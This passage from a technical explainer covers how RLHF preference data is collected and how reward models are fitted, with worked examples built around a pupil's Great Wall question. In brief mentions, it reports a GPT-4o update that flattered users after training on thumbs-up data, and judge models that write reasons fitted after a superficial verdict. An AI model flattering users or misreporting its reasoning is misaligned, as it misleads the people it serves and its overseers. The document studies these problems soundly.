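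The disadvantage is that a policy's answers resemble one another. If a developer independently draws two answers to the pupil's request, they are identical with probability 0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.38, in which case a rater learns nothing from comparing them. Even with four draws, C is missing 41% of the time (0.8⁴).

A model's answers to the same prompt rarely match word for word, but they can share the same outlook. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) showed 15,000 people in five countries everyday prompts with answers chosen to reflect different values. Within every country, people varied widely in whether they preferred traditional or secular answers, and in whether they preferred answers that stressed security or self-expression. The English answers of 21 language models were almost all secular and favoured self-expression, a combination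 that matched only 41% of people's preferences. On average, a set of four sampled answers contained a traditional one 15% of the time, and raising the temperature did not reliably help.

They address this by asking one model to write four answers at once that "represent diverse values". This raised the share of sets with a traditional answer to 60%. When the team then trained models to favour a particular value, the models' win rates rose from near chance to between about 70% and 90%. GPT-4o both supplied the preferences and judged the results, so the experiments show that varied answers make a preference learnable, but not that users would be happier. The method should work reasonably well when answers must come from the current policy, because the policy can write all four itself, though it would rarely give some of them unprompted.

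### How many answers, and how strong a preference

Ranking several answers takes less work than judging every pair separately. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 comparisons, but they are closely related. When OpenAI shuffled them into the dataset as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so OpenAI kept all the comparisons for one prompt together in a single training step. Choosing the best of four answers takes less effort than ranking them, but it yields only three comparisons and leaves the order of the other answers unknown.

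Raters can also record how strongly they prefer an answer. A five-point scale might run from "A is much better" to "B is much better" with a tie in the middle, while an eight-point scale has no midpoint, so raters must choose. Lambert observes that developers have often collected these strengths but trained only on which answer was preferred. Christiano and colleagues counted a tie as half a win for each side and dropped pairs that raters said they could not compare, whereas Bansal and colleagues discarded ties.

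*From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) cites evidence that asking people only to choose between answers favours assertive or rhetorically striking ones. It also cites evidence that combining comparisons with ratings and written descriptions can produce better reward models than using any one of the three alone.

### What raters are told to value

OpenAI asked InstructGPT's raters to put helpfulness first when they produced training data, and truthfulness and harmlessness first when they evaluated the finished models. A rater has some reason to choose B under the first instruction, because the pupil asked for that sentence, but A is clearly the better choice under the second. OpenAI also stopped asking whether an answer was "potentially harmful", because raters had to speculate about how people would use the answer. It asked more specific questions instead, such as whether the answer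 denigrated a protected group.

Anthropic collected one set of comparisons for helpfulness and another for harmlessness. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) trained one reward model on each set and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick an assistant into giving harmful answers. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer above the safe one 52% of the time. The harmlessness model did so only 4% of the time, but was no better than chance at recognising helpful answers to ordinary requests. The combined model preferred the harmful answer 25% of the time. Its input did not show which instruction each rater had followed, so it learned a compromise between the two.

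### Who makes the comparisons

**Paid raters** are expensive and slow to organise. Lambert describes a contract of about $500,000 as small. It might deliver weekly batches over six weeks, and the developer will probably discard much of the early data while the instructions are still changing. For the Community Alignment dataset, Zhang and colleagues paid raters between $28 and $90 an hour, depending on country and education. They also trained the raters, tested their attention and checked their written explanations. In return, developers control the instructions and know who the raters are, though the public usually doesn't know who they are. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* cites an analysis that found developers of major models virtually stopped reporting their raters' backgrounds after 2022.

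Experts are even scarcer, and developers have to book them weeks ahead for work on mathematics or code. Experts can catch errors that other raters miss, but even people who know a task well disagree. In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time.

Comparisons from **users** cost almost nothing to collect, and users know what they wanted. Some products occasionally show two answers and ask which is better, and the public site Arena does this for models from many companies. Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are simpler, but they rate only one answer, so they don't produce a comparison. Training on users' reactions can also reward the wrong behaviour. OpenAI partly blamed thumbs-up data for a GPT-4o update that flattered users, which it withdrew in 2025.

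Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *WildReward*, looked for feedback in the messages users sent after a model's answer. Of 10,000 such messages, 82% contained no clear feedback, 17% were negative and 1% were positive. After filtering, the team had 186,000 labelled answers, and an 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on them performed about as well on several benchmarks as models trained on conventional comparisons. With the amount of data held fixed, feedback from more users gave better results. But users also complained when a model correctly refused a request, and the team corrected just 572 labels that resulted from such complaints. Without that correction, the 4-billion-parameter version's accuracy at preferring justified refusals fell from 90% to 29%.

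**AI feedback** goes back to Anthropic's Constitutional AI (2022). *Preference learning in shades of gray* (Oprea and Bâra, 2026) describes that method as reducing the need for human labels by using AI judgements guided by explicit principles. For instance, a judge given a principle against misleading the user would choose A over B. Developers have since expanded such principles into detailed rubrics. Bansal and colleagues paid $600 for 46,500 comparisons from GPT-3.5, or about 1.3 cents each, which included asking every question twice with the order of the answers reversed. GPT-3.5 agreed with the majority of three human raters 60.5% of the time, compared with 62.7% for a fourth human.

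Asking twice matters because AI judges often favour an answer for its position. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) found this bias mostly in close pairs, which are also the pairs people find it hardest to agree on. It also found that a judge's consistency was a poor predictor of its agreement with human ratings. Unlike the scattered errors of a large group of people, one judge's systematic errors do not average out with more data.

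The mix of human and AI comparisons behind the leading models of 2025 and 2026 is not public. Lambert reports that many teams new to RLHF skip human comparisons and use AI feedback or a ready-made reward model, as Amazon did for Rufus-Air.

### How much disagreement limits accuracy

Suppose that each of InstructGPT's raters, with their 73% rate of agreement, picks the majority's answer with the same probability p on every comparison. Two raters agree if both pick it or neither does, so

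p² + (1 − p)² = 0.73, which gives p ≈ 0.84.

Even a perfect predictor of the majority would then match a single rater only about 84% of the time. The limit could be as low as 73%. If raters were unanimous on 46% of comparisons and split evenly on the rest, they would also agree 73% of the time (0.46 + 0.54 × 0.5), but no predictor could match a single rater more often than that. Other patterns of disagreement give limits between these two. InstructGPT's reward models matched their own raters 72.4% of the time, which is much closer to the limit than it first appears. For raters whose judgements were not in the training data, the figure was 69.6%.

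The pattern also determines whether extra raters are worth paying for. In the first case, the majority vote of three raters matches the overall majority 93% of the time, compared with 84% for one rater. In the second case, more raters cannot settle the evenly split comparisons.

Some disagreement may not reflect preferences. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, draw on decades of survey research in which people answered questions they had no opinion about, or changed their answers when the wording changed. In two datasets of human feedback, they removed the raters who gave the most inconsistent responses. The majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. This shows that the choice of raters matters a great deal, but not that the new verdicts are better, since inconsistent raters may also hold different views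 from the rest.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend handling disagreement between raters according to its cause. Developers should give little or no weight to a judgement with no preference behind it. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, developers need to fix the instructions. Consistency checks won't reveal this problem, because both raters may be perfectly consistent. Only the disagreement that remains after these steps is a real conflict of preferences.

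### A mild majority and a strong minority

Suppose that 60% of pupils slightly prefer the short correction, A, to the long one, C. The other 40% get almost nothing from A and a lot from C, and would even prefer the false sentence, B, to a curt reply like A. The numbers are the value of each answer to these pupils, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 0.6 | 0 | 0.5 |
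| Minority (40%) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Average | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.66 |

If developers compare only A and C, and everyone picks the answer they prefer, A wins 60% of the time. A reward model fitted to these comparisons gives A the higher score, even though C is worth much more on average. Siththaranjan and colleagues describe a similar case in which an assistant for college applicants learns to leave out information about Pell Grants, which help students from low-income families, because most of its users are well off and find the information slightly annoying.

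With more than two answers, fitting adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. Answers with higher scores have more predicted wins, so the scores rank the answers by their overall share of wins. The *Borda count*, a long-established voting rule, produces the same ranking. This result assumes unlimited data in which raters compare every pair equally often.

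With B included, A wins 60% of its comparisons, C wins 70% and B wins 20%. The fitted scores are 0.31 for C, 0 for A and −1.24 for B. Adding a poor answer has reversed the order of the two good ones, so the reward model predicts that C beats A 58% of the time, although A beats C in 60% of their comparisons.

The reversal helps the minority here only because of which other answer was in the set. The majority could also undo it by falsely claiming to prefer B to C. C's share would then fall to 40% and A would come first again, with B, the false sentence, second at 50%. Voting theorists have long known that the Borda count rewards this kind of misreporting.

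Siththaranjan and colleagues show that preference learning ranks answers by their average value when the variation between raters is similar for every answer. In general, though, no method can recover that ranking from anonymous comparisons. They also point out that giving less weight to extreme preferences is sometimes desirable, since a small group with very strong views could otherwise control the result.

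### Measuring the loss

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, divide the best average value any policy could achieve by the average value of the policy that training produces. They define *distortion* as the largest this ratio can be over all possible populations. For this population, a policy that always gives A has a ratio of 0.66/0.40 = 1.65.

Their analysis assumes that people choose somewhat randomly, but pick the answer they prefer more reliably when the difference in value is large. A person who values two answers at u and v picks the first with probability 1/(1 + e^(−s(u − v))), where s measures how closely choices follow values. This randomness is useful because it lets the strength of people's preferences affect the result. With s = 5, the pupils in the majority choose A over C only 62% of the time, while the minority choose C 98% of the time. C then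 wins 0.6 × 0.38 + 0.4 × 0.98 = 62% of all comparisons. The majority would outvote the minority only if its members expressed their mild preference reliably.

Some loss is still unavoidable. If each person supplies one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(s/2) × (1 + e^(−s)) / (1 − e^(−s)),

which is about 2.5 for s = 5. When s is large, the worst case for RLHF is at least about twice this limit, even without a restriction on KL divergence. With one, it can grow exponentially in s. Direct preference methods such as DPO, which train on the comparisons without a separate reward model, have the same problem in this analysis.

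*Nash learning from human feedback* does reach the limit. It looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a head-to-head vote. This guarantee covers only the worst case, so it does not make Nash learning better for every population. If the pupils always chose the answer they preferred, Nash learning would select A, which beats both others 60 to 40, while ordinary preference learning on all three answers would select C. Nobody has shown how close real users come to the worst case.

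### Serving more than one group

So far, every pupil has received the same policy. If the assistant knew which group a pupil belonged to, it could give A to the majority and C to the minority, for an average value of 0.72, higher than any single answer achieves. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends the distortion results to policies of this kind. Its method gives the same worst-case guarantee to every group on a list at once, even when one person belongs to several groups. In a test based on people's ratings of four coffees, distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. Developers have to name the groups beforehand and know each user's membership. Rating coffees is also much simpler than judging open-ended text.

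Any such method needs data that preserves disagreement. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites earlier work in which majority voting under-represented some demographic groups, and nobody can check for this once the data is pooled. The Community Alignment dataset keeps each rater's choices separate. It has 233,319 comparisons from 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts. Anthropic's widely used dataset came from 115 people, with one rater per prompt. A more varied panel lets developers see which preferences they are combining, but they still have to decide how to combine them.

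Another approach is to have the reward model predict a range of opinion. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained models to output a distribution of scores for each answer, then judged answers by its low end. On the combined Anthropic data, this cut the rate of preferring jailbroken answers from 25%, for an ordinary reward model, to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell by two points. Judging by the low end would also favour C for the pupils, since C is worth at least 0.5 to everyone and A is worth only 0.1 to the minority. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) applies the idea to datasets in which several people judged each comparison, so the model can learn from actual disagreements between raters.

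Developers can also adapt the reward model to each person. Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, built one that reads a few example comparisons before scoring and needs no further training. Its accuracy on RM-Bench, a test for reward models, rose from 60.5% to 70.8% as it received more examples. RM-Bench has one correct choice per pair, so this result shows that the model can learn a standard from examples, but not that it would satisfy particular users. Personal reward models also worsen the bias towards agreement, because a pupil who always chooses answers that agree with them would teach the model to prefer such answers. The developer would have to decide whether to allow this.

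## Fitting a reward model to the comparisons

### From wins to scores

A comparison records only which of two answers won, but preference training needs a score for any single answer, including answers that nobody has compared. Developers usually get from one to the other with the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each item i a positive strength pᵢ and assumes that i beats j with probability

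P(i beats j) = pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)

An item with strength 3 therefore beats an item with strength 2 in 60% of comparisons. A neural network can output negative numbers as well as positive ones, so developers write each strength as e^(rᵢ), where rᵢ is the score. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(rᵢ) gives

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give σ(0) = 0.5, and a lead of 2 gives σ(2) ≈ 0.88. Chess ratings use the same formula in different units.

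Fitting means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. If the comparisons are independent, their joint probability is a product with one factor per comparison. Taking the negative logarithm turns the product into a sum, in which each comparison contributes

L = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser)

This is the cross-entropy loss from instruction fine-tuning again, except that there are two possible outcomes instead of a whole vocabulary of tokens.

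The loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 10 to every score changes nothing, and a score of 0 has no special meaning. When raters compare only answers to the same prompt, as they usually do, the loss also does not determine how scores for different prompts relate. A network could add 3 to the score of every answer about poetry without any penalty. In practice, scores seem to be more comparable across prompts than this suggests. *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on the model of that name, found that average reward scores broadly tracked the quality ratings people gave to single answers on a seven-point scale. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, see no inherent advantage in restricting comparisons to one prompt, and their analysis favours comparing answers across prompts.

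### Fitting the pupil's three answers

Suppose that raters have compared two pairs of answers to the Great Wall request. The short correction, A, beats the false sentence, B, in 60% of comparisons, and the long correction, C, beats A in 62%. Nobody has compared B with C. Since only differences matter, A's score can be 0. Reversing the sigmoid then gives the other two:

r_A − r_B = ln(0.60/0.40) ≈ 0.41, so B scores about −0.4

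r_C − r_A = ln(0.62/0.38) ≈ 0.49, so C scores about 0.5

The model can now predict the missing comparison. C leads B by 0.9, and σ(0.9) is about 0.71, so C should beat B 71% of the time. (The scores in the previous section were different because those pupils compared all three pairs and always chose the answer they preferred.)

A real network reaches its scores gradually. After each comparison, training pushes the winner's score up and the loser's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite result. At the fitted scores, the model gives A a 60% chance against B, so a win for A produces a push of 0.4. A win for B is less likely and produces a push of 0.6 in the other direction. Over 100 comparisons, the 60 smaller pushes add up to 24 and so do the 40 larger ones, so they cancel and the scores stop moving.

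The average loss on these comparisons of A and B is then 0.67, barely below the 0.69 of a model that scores every answer the same. The loss can therefore be high because the raters disagree, even when the model fits their choices as well as possible.

### The network behind the score

A reward model is built from an ordinary language model. Developers remove the layer that converts the model's internal state into scores for the next token and replace it with a linear layer that outputs one number. In an 8-billion-parameter model, the internal state at each token might be 4,096 numbers. The new layer multiplies each by a learned weight and adds up the results.

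The program reads the score at the last token of the answer. A language model processes text from left to right, so this is the only position where the internal state can reflect the whole prompt and the whole answer. During training, the program runs the network on the winner and the loser separately and computes the loss from the difference between their scores. It then adjusts both the body and the new layer.

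Meta started Llama 2's reward models from versions of the chat model so that they would have the same knowledge as the policy. A reward model with less knowledge than the policy could give high scores to confident false claims that it cannot detect. The reward model can also inherit values from the starting model, and training on the comparisons may not remove them.

Lambert describes training for a single pass over the data as the most common practice, and Meta found that longer training could cause overfitting. The loss function helps explain the overfitting. If raters compared answers A and B once and preferred A, the loss keeps falling as the gap between the two answers' scores grows, so no finite scores minimise it. Repeated passes give the network more opportunity to widen such gaps by memorising individual pairs.

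Each pair of answers is normally compared only once in this work, unlike in traditional statistical uses of Bradley-Terry. Sun and colleagues contrast this with the public chatbot arena, where 130 models had played over 26,000 matches each on average, plenty for estimating a separate score for each model. A preference dataset with N answers often has only N/2 comparisons, too few to estimate a separate score for each answer. The reward model instead computes every score from the network's representation of the text, so a comparison about the Great Wall can also inform the scores of answers about other false premises. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a network working from fixed representations, the error in the predicted probabilities shrinks to zero as the data grows. The proof assumes that the true reward varies smoothly with the representation, which nobody can check directly.

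### Strong preferences and full rankings

The basic loss treats a narrow win and an overwhelming one alike. For Llama 2, Meta's raters also recorded how much better the winner was, on a four-point scale, and Meta subtracted a margin m that grew with the strength of the preference:

L = −ln σ(r_winner − r_loser − m)

Suppose a rater finds C much better than B, and the margin is 1. C's lead of 0.9 is less than the margin, so the push to widen it rises from 0.29 to about 0.53. With a margin, σ of the score difference no longer gives the predicted win rate.

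Meta tested the margin on its helpfulness data. These are the reward model's accuracies, in per cent, by how strongly the raters preferred the winner:

| Margin | Significantly better | Better | Slightly better | Negligibly better or unsure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.1 | 66.9 | 59.8 | 54.5 | 62.5 |
| Small | 80.4 | 67.3 | 60.4 | 55.0 | 63.0 |
| Large | 80.7 | 67.5 | 60.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 |

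The average gain of half a point was small, and the margin also pushed scores towards two extremes. Meta thought this could cause trouble because reinforcement learning can be sensitive to the distribution of rewards. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Meta removed the margin from the next generation after seeing its benefit diminish as the data grew. For some prompts, Meta asked annotators to edit the winning answer, which produced a ranking with the edited answer first, the original winner second and the loser third.

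Developers can split a ranking into pairs, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT, and divide the loss by the number of pairs so that a prompt with nine ranked answers does not count 36 times as much as a prompt with two. Alternatively, they can fit the whole ranking at once with the Plackett-Luce model, which treats it as a series of choices, with the best answer chosen from all of them, the second best from those that remain, and so on. With the pupil's fitted scores, C comes first with probability e^0.49 / (e^0.49 + e^0 + e^−0.41), about 0.50, and A then beats B with probability 0.6, so the ranking C, A, B has a probability of about 0.30. For two answers, the formula reduces to Bradley-Terry. Lambert cites Starling 7B and 34B as early open models trained with Plackett-Luce, but says that no modification to the basic loss has become a single best practice.

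### Separate scores for separate qualities

For Llama 2, Meta trained separate reward models for helpfulness and safety, to avoid a compromise between the two like the one in Anthropic's combined data. The reward was the safety score if the prompt was tagged as likely to draw out an unsafe answer or if the safety score was below 0.15, and the helpfulness score otherwise. In Meta's tests, 89% of the answers below that threshold were unsafe, but the threshold caught only 55% of the unsafe answers.

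The safety model was poor at judging helpfulness, with 56.2% accuracy against the helpfulness model's 63.2%. The difference was much smaller on safety comparisons, where the safety model scored 64.5% and the helpfulness model 62.8%. These overall figures therefore support using separate models more for the sake of helpfulness than for safety.

Whoever writes a fixed rule has to decide in advance which quality matters for which prompt. In *VRM*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) have the network estimate this instead. One part of the network takes only the prompt and produces weights for qualities such as honesty and harmlessness. Honesty might get more weight for the Great Wall request than for a birthday poem, for example. Another part extracts features of the text from the prompt and the answer, and a final part combines these with the weights into one score, which enters the usual Bradley-Terry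 loss. To help train the weights, the researchers use GPT-4's scores for the individual qualities in their dataset.

### Scores with uncertainty

An ordinary reward model's 60% prediction doesn't indicate whether it is based on many similar comparisons or almost none. Hong and colleagues, whose model reads example comparisons before scoring, add a second output for confidence. For each pair of answers, the two outputs define a Beta distribution, a standard distribution over probabilities. Its mean is the usual Bradley-Terry prediction, and its width depends on the confidence. A 60% prediction might have a standard deviation of 20 percentage points when confidence is low and 2 when it is high.

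They also penalise distance from a uniform distribution, in which every win rate is equally likely, and the penalty weakens as the model sees more examples. This gives each training pair a finite best fit. With the penalty's basic weight set to 1, the best prediction for the winner is 0.67 after one example and 0.94 after sixteen, whereas the ordinary loss would push it towards 1. The penalty limits how confident the model becomes about its training pairs, but it does not guarantee that the scores will stay reliable once a policy trains against them. Ensembles, which measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several reward models, do not guarantee this either.

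### Scores for steps of reasoning

One score at the end of a long solution does not show where the solution went wrong. Two other kinds of reward model give more detail, and neither needs comparisons. An *outcome reward model* learns from solutions labelled correct or incorrect, and predicts at every token how likely the final answer is to be correct. A *process reward model* learns from labels on individual steps, typically correct, neutral or incorrect.

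When a solution reaches the right answer despite a mistake, the outcome label marks every token as correct, including the faulty step, while the process label marks that step as wrong. Process labels take more work to collect, though developers can estimate them by completing the solution many times from a given step and counting how often it reaches the right answer.

Developers also have to combine the step scores into one. If each of five steps has a 0.9 probability of being correct, the average and the minimum are both 0.9, but the product is 0.59. Taking the minimum penalises a single bad step heavily, and taking the product also penalises length.

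### What Bradley-Terry assumes

Sun and colleagues state the assumptions about raters that the formula requires. Each answer has a fixed value. Each rater adds a personal bias to each answer's value and picks the answer with the higher total. Across raters, the difference between the two biases follows a logistic distribution with the same spread for every prompt and pair of answers.

The logistic shape is probably the least important of these. Replacing it with a normal distribution gives the Thurstone model (1927), which also predicts that C beats B 71% of the time. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) treats each answer's quality as a probability distribution, which gives a more general model that includes Bradley-Terry as a special case.

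The assumption of constant spread is harder to defend, because raters agree much more about some answers than about others. Mixed groups of raters cause further errors. In the population from the previous section, the majority and the minority both preferred C to B, so C would probably have won well over 71% of direct comparisons with B.

Sun and colleagues argue that exact probabilities are often unnecessary. To pick the best of several answers, a developer needs only their order, and a simple classifier trained to separate winning answers from losing ones can also learn that order. In reinforcement learning, the size of the scores matters too, because the reward is balanced against the KL penalty. Doubling every score leaves the order unchanged but has the same effect as halving β.

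### Cyclic preferences

Giving each answer a single score puts all the answers in one ranking, but majority preferences don't always fit one. Suppose three pupils rank the answers A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B. Each pupil is consistent, but A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two votes to one. Every answer wins half its comparisons, so Bradley-Terry gives all three the same score and predicts an even split for every pair.

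The general preference model, which Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, propose, gives each answer a list of numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, answer i has two numbers, aᵢ and bᵢ, and the model predicts

P(i beats j) = σ(aᵢbⱼ − bᵢaⱼ)

If b is 1 for every answer, this is the Bradley-Terry model with a as the score. But a and b can also be the coordinates of an arrow, which lets the model represent cycles. If three answers have arrows of length 1 pointing 120 degrees apart, each answer has a 70% chance of beating the next one round the circle. The network still processes each answer only once. An older kind of model processes two answers together and can also represent cycles, but it has to run 36 times to compare every pair among nine answers, and its output may change with the order of the two answers.

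Zhang and colleagues built four datasets of artificial cycles from answers rated on several qualities. Their model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley-Terry models scored between 50% and 63%. No ranking could have done much better, since a ranking can get at most two of the three pairs in a cycle right. On RewardBench, a general test of choosing the better answer, the best version of their model beat Bradley-Terry by 7.4 points with a 2-billion-parameter network but by only 1.3 points with an 8-billion-parameter one.

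The gains in policy training are less convincing. Policies trained with the general preference model had higher win rates in all 12 comparisons that Zhang and colleagues made, but their answers were also longer. After a statistical correction for length, the policies trained with a Bradley-Terry model had higher win rates in 10 of the 12. Much of the apparent improvement may therefore come from a preference for longer answers.

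Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity*, identify another weakness. Suppose A, B and C form a cycle, and a fourth answer, D, beats all three. With two numbers per answer, an arrow can beat only arrows within half a turn on one side of it, so D cannot beat all three if they are spread evenly round the circle. Using more numbers per answer allows more arrangements, but for any fixed length, there is some cycle that no single answer can beat in full. Huang and colleagues therefore add an ordinary Bradley-Terry score to the cyclic part, so D can beat the others by having a high enough score. On RewardBench 2, a harder successor to RewardBench, this improved accuracy by 1.23 points with a 2-billion-parameter network.

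Training a policy on cyclic preferences also requires a different goal, because no answer is best. Nash learning's goal, a policy that no rival beats, still works here:

max over policies π, min over rivals π′, of P(π beats π′)

For the three pupils, a policy that always gives A loses two thirds of the time to one that always gives C. A policy that gives each answer a third of the time wins half its comparisons against any rival, and no policy can guarantee more. Some methods approximate such a policy by sampling several answers from the current policy, estimating how often each beats the others, and making the frequent winners more probable.

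The advantage matters more to developers the more often cycles occur in real comparisons of answers. Both teams demonstrated it on cycles that they had constructed, so their results are little evidence of how common cycles are in practice. Bradley-Terry remains the usual choice.

### What better data gives

Improving the comparisons seems to have helped more than changing the loss. *Skywork-Reward* (2024) tested several alternative losses and found that plain Bradley-Terry gave the best balance. Some of the alternatives did slightly better in particular categories but worse in ordinary chat.

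For its next release, the company worked mostly on the data. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, gathered 40 million comparisons, mostly from public datasets, and kept 26 million. In the first stage, people checked a small share of the comparisons under a detailed protocol. Language models labelled more of them, with similar human-checked examples in the prompt. After each of eight rounds, the team looked for new comparisons resembling those the current reward model got wrong. In the second stage, the team applied the resulting models to millions more comparisons without human help.

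Their main 8-billion-parameter model, trained with the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, averaged 85.8% across seven tests. The best earlier open model, which had 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%. The improvement depended on checking the comparisons as well as on their number. In an earlier version of the project, adding 12 million unchecked comparisons failed to improve on the starting model. About 290,000 checked ones were enough to beat the earlier 70-billion-parameter model.

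In smaller experiments, checking raised the average score most when people had both guidance and tools. Filtering by language models alone raised it by 0.1 points, which could be chance. People who saw only the conversation and the two answers raised it from 71.0 to 71.4. Adding notes on what a good answer to each request needed raised it to 72.1, and the full protocol, which also added tools such as search engines, raised it to 74.2. A rater following that protocol would have to look up whether the Great Wall is visible from the Moon before choosing between the answers to the pupil's request.

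Liu and colleagues suggest that their language-model judges may have been too weak, so newer judges could do better without human help. The second stage accepted a comparison without further checking if the current reward model already agreed with the label, so an error that the dataset and the reward model shared could enter the training data.

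## Scoring with written criteria and judge models

An ordinary reward model gives a score without a reason. If it scores the long correction, C, above the short one, A, the developer cannot tell whether C's explanation, headings or length raised its score. Many recipes from 2025 and 2026 therefore replace or supplement the learned score with a *judge model*, a language model that assesses answers in words. One attraction, according to Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, is that people can read the criteria behind the reward. Another is that developers can change what they reward by editing text. Constitutional AI applied the same written principles to every prompt, whereas many newer systems use separate criteria for each prompt.

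### Generative reward models

A *generative reward model* writes an assessment before it scores an answer or picks the better of two. *Making Evaluation Explicit Is Not Enough* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes STEP-GRM, which was built from Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and trained in three steps. It lists criteria for the prompt, decides which answer is better on each or calls a tie, and then picks an overall winner.

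1. A much larger Qwen model wrote assessments in this format for about 109,000 existing comparisons. The team discarded assessments that picked the wrong winner and fine-tuned STEP-GRM on 20,000 of the rest.
2. They split another 10,000 assessments into single criteria and used them to train a separate model, the probe. The probe sees one criterion at a time and never sees the overall verdict.
3. Reinforcement learning on 5,000 harder comparisons gave STEP-GRM one point for the right winner, up to one point for agreeing with the probe on individual criteria, and a little for correct formatting. An additional loss used good reference criteria to guide its choice of criteria.

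The team included the probe because a model can pick a winner on superficial grounds and then write reasons to fit. When they rewarded the model only for picking the right winner, accuracy rose from 72.8% to 74.9%, but accuracy on the individual criteria fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. The full method reached 76.7% and 65.8%. A plausible written assessment may therefore not reflect how the model reached its verdict.

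Writing assessments takes far more computation than producing one number, and the benefit depends on how developers use the extra computation. In *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models*, Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues (2025) had their judge score every criterion 25 times and averaged the scores. This made judging the slowest part of their process, and they found they could sample far fewer scores with only a modest loss of accuracy.

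Comparing answers with one another seems to be a better use of the computation. *MatrixReward* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 on groups of eight answers to each prompt, which make 28 pairs. With four criteria, judging every pair on each criterion separately takes 112 requests, while judging all the criteria together takes 28. Across four benchmarks, the trained models averaged 63.0 with separate judgments, 62.2 with joint judgments, and 57.9 when the judge scored each answer on its own. However, the same Qwen3.6 model supplied the rewards and graded the benchmarks, so some of the gain may be specific to that judge.

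Extra computation also cannot make up for poor criteria. For *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) selected 1,147 difficult comparisons, in many of which the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Three scalar reward models, which output only a number, scored between 47% and 50%, no better than guessing. Judges that wrote their own criteria reached about 58%, and human-written criteria raised accuracy by about another 27 points. Extra computation kept helping judges that used human-written criteria, but it helped less and less when models wrote the criteria.

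### Rubrics as rewards

A *rubric* is a list of written criteria, usually with a weight for each. In the simplest version, a judge model marks each criterion as met (1) or not met (0), and the reward is the weighted share that the answer meets:

r(x, y) = Σ wₖcₖ(x, y) / Σ wₖ

Suppose a developer writes three criteria for the request about the Great Wall:

| Criterion | Weight | A (short correction) | B (false sentence) | C (long correction) |
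|---|---|---|---|---|
| States that the Wall is not visible from the Moon | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Is no longer than two sentences | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Explains why | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.8** | **0.3** | **0.7** |

With the weights in the table, A comes first. If the developer leaves out brevity, the remaining weights add up to 0.7, so C comes first with a score of 1, followed by A with 0.5/0.7 = 0.71 and B with 0. C also comes first, by 0.8 to 0.7, if the developer keeps brevity but swaps its weight with the explanation's. In the comparisons from the previous section, C beat A 62% of the time, so the rubric in the table would train the policy towards the answer that most of those raters rejected.

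Developers rarely write rubrics by hand for thousands of prompts. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had OpenAI models write 7 to 20 criteria per prompt, guided by a reference answer. Essential criteria had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and those about avoiding known pitfalls 0.9. Giving the judge model the whole rubric and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10 worked better overall than adding up the weighted criteria, though it makes the reward harder to interpret. Using the same generic criteria for every prompt did worse than either method.

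### Comparisons with other rewards

Gunjal and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 as the policy and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by doctors, their best rubric method achieved a relative improvement of up to 31% over a judge that rated answers without a rubric. The gain was 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions. None of the baselines was a reward model trained on comparisons, so the experiment does not show that rubrics beat ordinary preference modelling.

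GPT-4o-mini also graded the HealthBench answers, so the policy may have learned to suit that particular judge. The smaller gain on GPQA is more reliable evidence because its questions have fixed answers. Much of the benefit seems to come from the reference answers. In another HealthBench experiment, a policy trained with a judge that had a reference answer but no rubric scored 31.7%. Rubrics written without reference answers gave 32.0%, and rubrics written with them gave 35.9%.

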